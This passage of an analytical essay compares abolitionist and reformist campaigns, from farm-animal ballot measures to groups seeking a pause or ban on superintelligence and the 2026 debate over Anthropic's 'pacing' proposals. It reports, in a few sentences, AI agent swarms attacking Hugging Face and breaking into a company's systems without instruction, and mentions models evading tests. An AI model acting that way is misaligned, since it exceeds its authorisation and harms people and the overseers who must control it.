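In November 2024, campaigners in two places asked voters to go beyond better housing for farm animals. Denver's measure would have banned slaughterhouses in the city, where the one large plant slaughtered lambs. Measure J in Sonoma County, a farming area north of San Francisco, would have phased out large animal farms over three years. Direct Action Everywhere, the group that had attacked the Whole Foods letter, helped lead the Sonoma campaign.

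| Vote | Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Cage-free eggs and more space for pigs and calves | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban on slaughterhouses | about 36% | about 64% |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Ban on large animal farms | about 15% | about 85% |

Even these two local bans were partial. People in Denver could still have bought lamb from elsewhere, and smaller farms in Sonoma could have stayed open. Yet both bans lost heavily, and the one in Sonoma, which is farming country, did far worse. Comparing them with Proposition 12 is not quite fair, because farm and meat interests campaigned hard against them but left most of the campaigning in 2018 to animal groups.

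Surveys also suggest that support for such bans is low. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a poll of 2,698 Americans who read arguments on both sides and explained their reasoning. About 16 percent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. In an earlier experiment with 700 people, support was 20 percent among those who only answered the question and 8 percent among those who first read the arguments and explained their reasoning. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If it is real, a long public debate would reduce support for a proposed ban, contrary to what abolitionists hope.

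### Money and professional staff

The sociologist Corey Wrenn has another explanation for why most large groups work for reform. In *Piecemeal Protest* (2019), she argues that once animal rights organisations became charities with salaried staff, they needed a steady income. Donors prefer goals that a group can reach and count, such as a company's cage-free pledge, and asking them to give up meat puts some of them off. Organisations therefore soften their demands and come to see radical critics as a threat to their income. In a blog post about Whole Foods, Wrenn also complained that advocacy which relies on companies normalises capitalism, which she thinks depends on inequality.

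The funding of Proposition 12 fits her account, since the reformers had more than twenty times as much money as the animal advocates who opposed them. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, has also spent heavily on cage-free campaigns.

Reformers can answer that causation may run the other way, with donors giving to these groups because they win. The Humane Society did not have to abandon abolition to attract donations, since it had never demanded it. Money and staff have also not made every group moderate. PETA is large and professional and still wants to end all use of animals, as does L214, the biggest French group working on farm animals. PETA's record complicates both sides' arguments, because it signed the Whole Foods letter and later opposed Proposition 12. A better test would track many groups' demands before and after they hired staff or won large grants, and would include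 some groups that turned the money down.

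## The campaign against superintelligence: who wants a pause and who wants a ban

Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, but several companies have announced it as a goal. Opponents are trying to stop them before they succeed, whereas whalers and egg farmers were already in business when campaigns against them began. The opponents of superintelligence disagree about whether anyone should ever build one, and about whether they may break the law to prevent it.

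Most of their groups date from 2023 or later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026), the letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Dutch city of Utrecht two months later.

### What each group would stop

| Group | What it would stop | What would end the halt |
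|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023 | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Stop AI | All development of general-purpose AI, with existing models destroyed | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Large training runs and some AI research | Safe ways of building AI, which its researchers want time to develop |
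| Stop the AI Race | Development of superintelligence, under a treaty between the United States and China | No condition reported |
| Pull the Plug | Harm from current AI products | No general halt; citizens' assemblies would decide how AI develops |

PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty that creates an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear plants, to approve large training runs. Its proposal would stop any general AI system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected by its developers to be more capable than GPT-4. Software that does one job, such as finding cancer in medical images, could continue. Developers could train a more powerful general system only if they could guarantee its safety.

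That condition could turn the pause into a permanent ban. The proposal says there may be no way to make AI do what people want, and in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". PauseAI later called its demand a "temporary pause", as quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. If the 2024 condition still applies, "temporary" is misleading, because nobody knows whether the pause would end.

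Stop AI asks for a permanent ban. In an undated proposal, it argues that no experiment could show that a system cleverer than any human will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". It also wants a new American agency whose members must believe that controlling such a system is impossible. This rule would make the ban very hard to lift, since anyone who came to think control was possible would no longer qualify.

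Stop AI would start by destroying every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It would then lower the limit to 10^12, one ten-trillionth as much, and phase out any neural network above it. The group compares this limit to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson could perform 80 trillion operations a second, so it would have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second. A limit that low would almost certainly prohibit the medical software PauseAI wants to exempt. Stop AI admits that moving fast could cause infrastructure to collapse, which it considers better than extinction.

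Despite these differences, PauseAI and Stop AI make more similar demands than their names suggest. Both would halt the most advanced AI work now, and neither sets a date for resuming it. If making AI safe turns out to be impossible, both would ban superintelligence forever. But if scientists find a way to prove a system safe, PauseAI would allow it under democratic control. Stop AI doesn't expect such a proof and would still have objections if one were found, including mass unemployment and its belief that human thought should "always remain at the forefront of intelligence".

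PauseAI's American branch also sees a pause as more than a short interruption. In *Pause World*, its director, Elmore, hopes a treaty would change the question from how much people can build to how much they should. She would accept a treaty between only the United States and China as a base for a wider one. In André Gorz's terms, the pause is a non-reformist reform, because it is supposed to create the institutions that decide what comes next.

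MIRI, a research institute whose leading figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has worked on a treaty, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft of 16 articles. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Scher modelled the draft on arms control. Countries that agree to retire nuclear weapons want to check that the others have done so, and they would want the same assurance about data centres. He said a treaty should ideally prevent the danger, let countries verify compliance and impose little burden, but admitted that the draft falls short of this in places.

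Inspectors would also have to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had similar trouble telling maintenance from new weapons. In May 2026 MIRI proposed a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026).

ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, lobbies politicians and buys advertising instead of holding demonstrations. According to Transformer, ControlAI's most notable success is a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by members of both houses of the British Parliament. Politicians can acknowledge that risk without choosing between a pause and a permanent ban, which makes signatures easier to collect but postpones that choice.

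Pull the Plug, a British group set up at the end of 2025, wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. These panels of ordinary people study a question and make recommendations, but Pull the Plug wants their decisions to be legally binding. An assembly might vote for a permanent ban or for no halt at all.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute issued the demand with the most famous supporters on 22 October 2025. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) listed Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signatories. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, also signed.

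*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text of the one-sentence statement. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports the project.

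The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" both conditions hold, but it does not oblige anyone to lift it afterwards. A researcher who wants to build superintelligence one day can sign because the statement leaves a way to do so. Someone who thinks no scientist could ever show that such a machine is controllable can also sign, expecting the prohibition to be permanent. So can someone who would reject even a perfectly safe superintelligence and hopes the public will never agree to it.

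The signatories' comments cover most of this range. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and said that by definition humans could neither understand nor control it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, denied that the statement was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a request for adequate safety measures. The blogger TheZvi gave his own interpretation of the statement in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

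A strict abolitionist could still object to signing the statement, because naming conditions suggests that superintelligence might become acceptable. Anti-abortion abolitionists object to waiting periods for a similar reason. The objection is weaker here because the statement permits no development of superintelligence in the meantime.

Signatories could find it harder to agree on when the conditions have been met. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus "broad", whether employees of AI companies count, or which country's public must agree. If a company announced a proof of safety and half the experts accepted it, Bengio and Fry might well disagree about what the statement required. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, had a date for review and a scientific committee to advise on it.

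The prohibition's exact scope is also unclear. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The introduction on the statement's website, as TheZvi reproduces it, speaks of AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could meet Hardin's looser definition years before the stricter one. PauseAI's limit on computing power gives regulators something they could measure before training starts, but neither definition does.

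In a poll the institute released alongside the statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who did not choose the status quo may want only modest rules or have no opinion. The 64 percent figure is a closer measure of support for the statement's proposal, though it comes from the campaign's own poll.

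### Unions, churches and YouTube creators

Two later statements attracted supporters whose main concern is not superintelligence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, presents itself as a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Famous individuals had signed the October statement, whereas these endorsers are organisations with their own members and staff. A teachers' union that worries about classrooms can bring far more people into politics than PauseAI can, though it will presumably have its own priorities when it talks to legislators.

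Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which is less than a ban. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Its backers are video creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers, though many people must subscribe to more than one of them. One creator signed because AI agents had broken into a company's systems in July 2026, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third was worried about misinformation.

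A slowdown is less than a pause, since companies could keep building more powerful systems, only more slowly. Further down the page, the organisers say they join the October call for no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree, and they cite a poll in which 68 percent of voters backed both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A visitor who signs the short text has asked only for a slowdown, but campaigners may later count that signature as support for a ban. The weaker wording has another drawback for people who want a halt, because the heads of leading AI companies had also begun to ask for a slowdown after a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in September 2026.

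### Why PauseAI and Stop AI separated

In February 2024, before they became rivals, PauseAI US and Sam Kirchner protested together outside OpenAI's offices. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which is separate from the international PauseAI group. Kirchner was organising under the name "No AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most mental tasks.

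Kirchner had met Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate and abortion-rights protests, through PauseAI, and both wanted to use civil disobedience. PauseAI US said in a public statement of November 2025 that its leaders had refused to let them take illegal actions, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and blocking the way out. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, who also attributes the split to tactics. Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter, likewise reports that he and Kirchner were drawn together by the direct action that PauseAI did not allow.

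In none of these accounts did the two sides split over whether a ban should be permanent. Stop AI's proposal is stricter than PauseAI's, and people willing to be arrested may also be more inclined to want a total ban. But PauseAI could not keep members who intended to break the law in its name, while it could have kept those who thought superintelligence would never be safe, since its own proposal allows for that possibility.

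PauseAI US enforces the rule strictly. Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, and organisers check placards for words or images, such as blood, that someone might take as a threat. At protests, one volunteer keeps the crowd from blocking the pavement. Elmore's group hopes to persuade members of Congress and fears that threats or lawbreaking would alienate them. Moderates in the nuclear freeze campaign had similar fears about protesters who broke into weapons sites.

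Stop AI's argument for breaking the law rests partly on publicity. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* says that blocking the company's entrances shows worried people that they can act too. The group also hopes to win the legal freedom to keep blocking them. After the police arrested three protesters in February 2025, the group looked forward to a trial in which a jury would hear about the danger of extinction. In November a member of its legal defence team walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena.

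Stop AI also relies on research into nonviolent campaigns, which found that movements had a very high success rate once 3.5 percent of a country's people took part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. As the proposal acknowledges, the research was about overthrowing tyrannical governments, so it is weak evidence of how many people it would take to close an AI company.

Stop AI was also unfriendly to the rest of the movement. Its protesters disrupted a conference of effective altruists, whose donors pay for much AI safety research, and one shouted during an event with Bengio. Transformer names Émile Torres, a prominent critic of both AI safety and effective altruism, as one of the group's best-known supporters.

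### Stop AI's crisis of November 2025

In autumn 2025, Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who calls himself Yakko. He wanted the group to talk less about extinction because, he said, people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner disliked the change. According to Morgan, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November and later asked Hall for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly struck him several times in the head. Hall also says that Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

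Stop AI expelled Kirchner. When members found his home unlocked and empty on 21 November, they warned the police and the major AI companies. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that afternoon. According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, but Stop AI said that day that it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

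Both groups distanced themselves from him at once. Stop AI disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and asked him to let his friends know he was safe. It ended the statement with "We will NEVER pause." PauseAI US condemned threats of violence and said it had never worked with Stop AI.

Stop AI had now lost both founders. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August 2025 after internal disputes, though the group later said it had removed him. The remaining members still demand a permanent ban, but their arguments for it now focus more on jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion have also advised them on looking after one another. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the organisers, described her aim as resisting billionaires who build harmful technology. A member who joins for that reason might be satisfied by strict public control of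 AI companies, which Stop AI's founders would not have accepted in place of a ban.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary weapon. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

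The suspect had posted on the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI, though both groups said he had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. A message from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after he was told it would.

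The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The campaigners had split over barricades, but they agreed on how to respond to the attack. Stop AI, the group most willing to break the law, rejected violence as firmly as the rest.

Critics focused more on what the campaigners had said before the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the existence of protest groups. He added that ignoring people's concerns can push a few of them towards violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's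 leaders, similarly argued for continuing to organise because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

One suspect and one missing activist are too few cases to settle this disagreement. Weiss-Blatt's worry is plausible, and Kaufmyn herself believed that fear of catastrophe had contributed to Kirchner's disappearance. But campaigners who sincerely expect extinction cannot entirely avoid alarming people. PauseAI's careful rules gave it limited protection, because anyone could join its public server and reporters then had to ask about the connection.

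### Marches, partners and money

PauseAI has been more relaxed about its partners' aims than about their methods. On 28 February 2026 it marched through London with Pull the Plug, whose co-founder Frieda Lurken had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called the march the largest protest specifically about AI to date. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the day, including a discussion meeting afterwards.

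PauseAI officially demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle. But many marchers had other concerns. Illustrators complained that AI companies had taken their work, and others worried about the water that data centres use. One speaker, who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. A musician suggested licensing legitimate uses, which would leave much of the industry running.

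PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". The nuclear freeze movement had argued over a similar mixture of causes before its New York rally. Sharing the march with other causes seems to have been worthwhile for PauseAI, since its London protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people. But it also meant that someone watching might not have known whether PauseAI wanted to stop superintelligence or rein in large technology companies.

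| Date in 2026 | City | Organisers | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | 300 |
| July | San Francisco | A coalition including PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race | 350 |
| 14 November | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 150 |
| November | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds |

PauseAI and Stop AI joined the same coalition for the July march in San Francisco, according to *San Francisco*, an article in the German party newspaper rf-news. Eight months earlier, PauseAI US had insisted that it did not work with Stop AI. By July both of Stop AI's founders had left, and the march was peaceful, with police closing streets for it. This suggests that the earlier quarrel was more about illegal action than about a permanent ban, since these changes would have eased only a disagreement over illegal action.

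The November protests returned to superintelligence itself. Stop the AI Race, which the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi founded after a hunger strike outside DeepMind in 2025, timed its rally for a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The group had announced demonstrations in about 20 cities. According to zougla.gr, one protester told AFP that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and that if the United States alone slowed down, China would. In London, PauseAI UK's marchers asked for a pause and tighter regulation. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three of them, all of whom spoke of extinction.

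These crowds are tiny compared with the freeze movement's New York rally. Groups this size depend heavily on a few donors, and Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. The institute, which organised the October statement, therefore also funds a group whose proposal specifies what to stop in far more detail than the statement does. It funds the publisher of Transformer too, as the newsletter discloses.

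Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supported cage-free egg campaigns. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of AI safety work, and ControlAI has criticised it at length.

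## Slowing down or stopping: the dispute of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked his industry to slow down, while campaigners wanted it to stop. His proposal came from inside the industry that the campaigners opposed, as did the 2011 agreement by American egg producers to give hens bigger cages. By contrast, governments had written the weak bills of 1833 and 1876, and two senators had promoted the build-down that drew moderates away from the nuclear freeze. People who feared superintelligence disagreed about whether a slowdown would help bring about a halt or take its place.

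### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

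He linked the idea of "pacing" to a letter of that July by employees of AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier", and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
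3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that time, which include better monitoring, tests that models cannot evade, and research into what happens inside models.

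Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every leading company. He also proposed two direct limits on speed. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and regulators would block any model that passed a given level of capability without a matching improvement in safety. Gupta, in *Anthropic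 CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the waiting period to a "control rod", which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei left the capability levels for a qualified agency to set and suggested none himself. A company could still use the new model for safety work during the waiting period, and the agency could extend the wait.

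Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei described these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI were great, and that it was possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would forbid development until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, whereas Amodei would allow it until his own company concluded that it was not. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thought Anthropic could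 build such systems safely, or why he expected to notice if it couldn't.

### Sanders and the permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted far more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compared a slowdown to only easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff. "You hit the brakes," he said. Casar responded to the second essay by saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

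The bill combines a moratorium on today's most advanced work with an outright ban on what that work might produce. Congress could end the moratorium by passing the rules, but the ban, as Common Dreams describes it, has no condition for ending. In that respect the bill is stricter than the 2025 statement and closer to Stop AI's demand than to PauseAI's.

Its chances improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But voters can dislike a nearby data centre without supporting a ban on superintelligence, and the party had not even decided yet which committee would handle AI. Donald Trump, who preferred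 to let the companies police themselves, could also veto any bill Congress passed.

### How much delay the offer would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, replied to Amodei the day after his second essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supported the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators, and called the waiting period promising. He used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much time each of Amodei's delays would gain.

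| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months before AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Anthropic's waiting period of 14 days, if it lasts throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

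The postponement does so little because Anthropic's researchers continue all their other work during it. The figure for the legal waiting period is generous, since Lifland assumed the law would take effect in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. His estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a much longer delay. But even if they are too low by half, the legal waiting period would gain only months, and Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

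This is Lifland's deepest disagreement with Amodei. The United States is nowhere near many years ahead of China, so a slowdown of that length would need China's agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei also wants talks with China, but his second essay mentions them only briefly, and Lifland took him to mean that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

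They also disagree about what to limit. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Amodei's rule would work only if someone can tell how dangerous a model is and whether its safety has kept up. Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued that nobody can yet do this reliably. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

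Prison abolitionists and animal rights campaigners have made the same complaint about regulation in general. Westover and Sheffield's version is narrower and easier to defend. They object to rules that rest on a judgement nobody knows how to make. A cap on computing power does not need that judgement, because a regulator would enforce it by measuring how much computing a company used for research, which is difficult but a matter of counting.

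Charlie Bullock, the senior policy director of the legal research group LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but did not trust Anthropic to support them. He said the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. In his essay, Amodei instead calls for a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backed it. The Humane Farming Association had similarly objected to the federal egg bill because it would have stopped states from setting stricter rules.

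### Scott Alexander's argument against stopping alone

People who agreed that Amodei's offer was too small fell out over what to demand in its place. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog *Astral Codex Ten*, published a post called "Against SURA". The initials are his own and stand for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He used them for the view that anyone who understands the danger must stop at once, whatever others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which covers three groups:

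- Companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect their rivals to carry on.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect other countries to continue.

Alexander's complaint was that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues without them.

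Alexander does want a halt. As Mowshowitz summarises the post, Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything one might do without a pause. He thinks Plan A is best and worth attempting, but he expects it to fail. He therefore thinks that in many of the futures where humanity comes through safely, Plan C worked.

Plan C depends on companies that worry about safety being ahead. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, these companies race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe, which they release just before the others catch up. If the worried companies have already closed, or worried employees have quit, the lead will belong to people who see no reason to use it for safety. Alexander therefore thinks that stopping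 unilaterally wrecks this fallback for the sake of a better chance at the global pause, and he doubts that it improves that chance.

The case for worried companies stopping alone depends heavily on humanity's chances without a global pause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would certainly prevent disaster. Without a pause, suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster if worried companies lead and a 30 percent chance if they have stopped. Keeping those companies in the race gives an overall chance of 55 percent. To do as well by stopping alone, they would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 percent to about 36 percent. But if humanity's chances without a pause are only 5 percent when worried companies lead and 4 percent when they don't, raising the chance of a pause to 11 percent would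 be enough.

Alexander recognises that people might support stopping alone for reasons of this kind. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks stopping alone makes sense only if one accepts some combination of four claims: efforts to make AI safe are very unlikely to succeed in a race, racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help alert the public.

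### Mowshowitz and Buterin reply

Mowshowitz conceded what he considered Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen, so the world as a whole would be foolish to have no fallback. But he denied that every person or group has to prepare for both outcomes. In his view, some can press for a halt while others work on safety inside the companies, and an action that mostly helps one plan may still help the other a little.

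Mowshowitz also distinguished between extreme and reasonable ways of stopping. If every worried researcher resigned tomorrow, the fallback plan would suffer. But if a few resigned and explained why in public, that might help both plans, since politicians and the remaining staff would hear the warning. He was unsure of the overall effect. He thought anyone who kept building something that might kill everyone would need an extremely good reason.

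Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself, arguing that it amounts in practice to what openly nationalist technologists already want. The plan's supporters and the nationalists both believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the right people to have it first, so both conclude that they should go faster. He judged the plan by a rule he had learned partly from Alexander's older essays, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thought Plan C failed this test because if every laboratory that trusted itself followed the plan, they would all race.

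This is a strong objection to Plan C as a policy for everyone. It works less well as advice to a single company whose competitors will race anyway, which was the case Alexander had in mind. Buterin claimed only medium confidence. He thought that AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area had moved from wanting a large coalition to trusting a small one, and that this change had led to both Plan C and the cruder nationalism. A small coalition of companies would also find it harder to persuade China that an eventual pause was not meant to keep China behind.

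### Where the sides part

Alexander, Mowshowitz and Lifland would all welcome a global halt that bound everyone. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race asked companies to promise to pause if every other AI company in the world did the same. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Alexander called this "a reasonable ask", but thought it so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mainly raise awareness. He reported that Anthropic had expressed interest without explicitly committing.

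Amodei's view of a joint halt is unclear. His fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to stop alone, but his belief in the benefits of AI could be a reason not to stop even if everyone else did. Alexander had asked company leaders whether they would want a pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to answer and suspected he would say no.

The disagreement about resigning is partly about how people influence a company. Amodei claims that people inside the industry can improve it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. His account is plausible, but it also reflects well on him. Amodei says the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Abolitionists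 in the 1830s had a similar argument over whether to work with churches that kept slaveholders as members.

Lifland wants the United States to pause unilaterally, before China has agreed to anything, but he has a plan for what to do if China refuses. Alexander's charge that people who would stop alone have no plan therefore doesn't apply to him. However, every month of the pause would use up part of the American lead on which the later plan depends. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow this, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Amodei also believes the country can take reasonable precautions, but he does not count a pause among them.

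Whether a partial slowdown leads to a halt probably depends on the kind of slowdown. For Amodei, the waiting period is an ordinary reform, because he wants companies to keep building and to do it safely. Lifland values even Anthropic's 14-day version partly because it gives companies practice at holding back. An agency that can lengthen a wait from 60 days to a year has much of the power it would need to order a pause. As with André Gorz's housing programme, the effect depends on who carries out the measure.

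The promise to pass a safety test is less useful to someone who wants a halt, because companies could pass a weak test and carry on with official approval. Campaigners would then have to argue against the regulator as well as the companies. Build-down had caused the freeze campaign similar trouble. Campaigners therefore have reason to choose carefully among Amodei's five principles, but little reason to oppose the outside evaluators, whom they would need to check compliance with a ban.

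### California's proposed cap

California may have to decide some of this first. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and he released their report on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals, including independent testing throughout a model's development and powers to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement.

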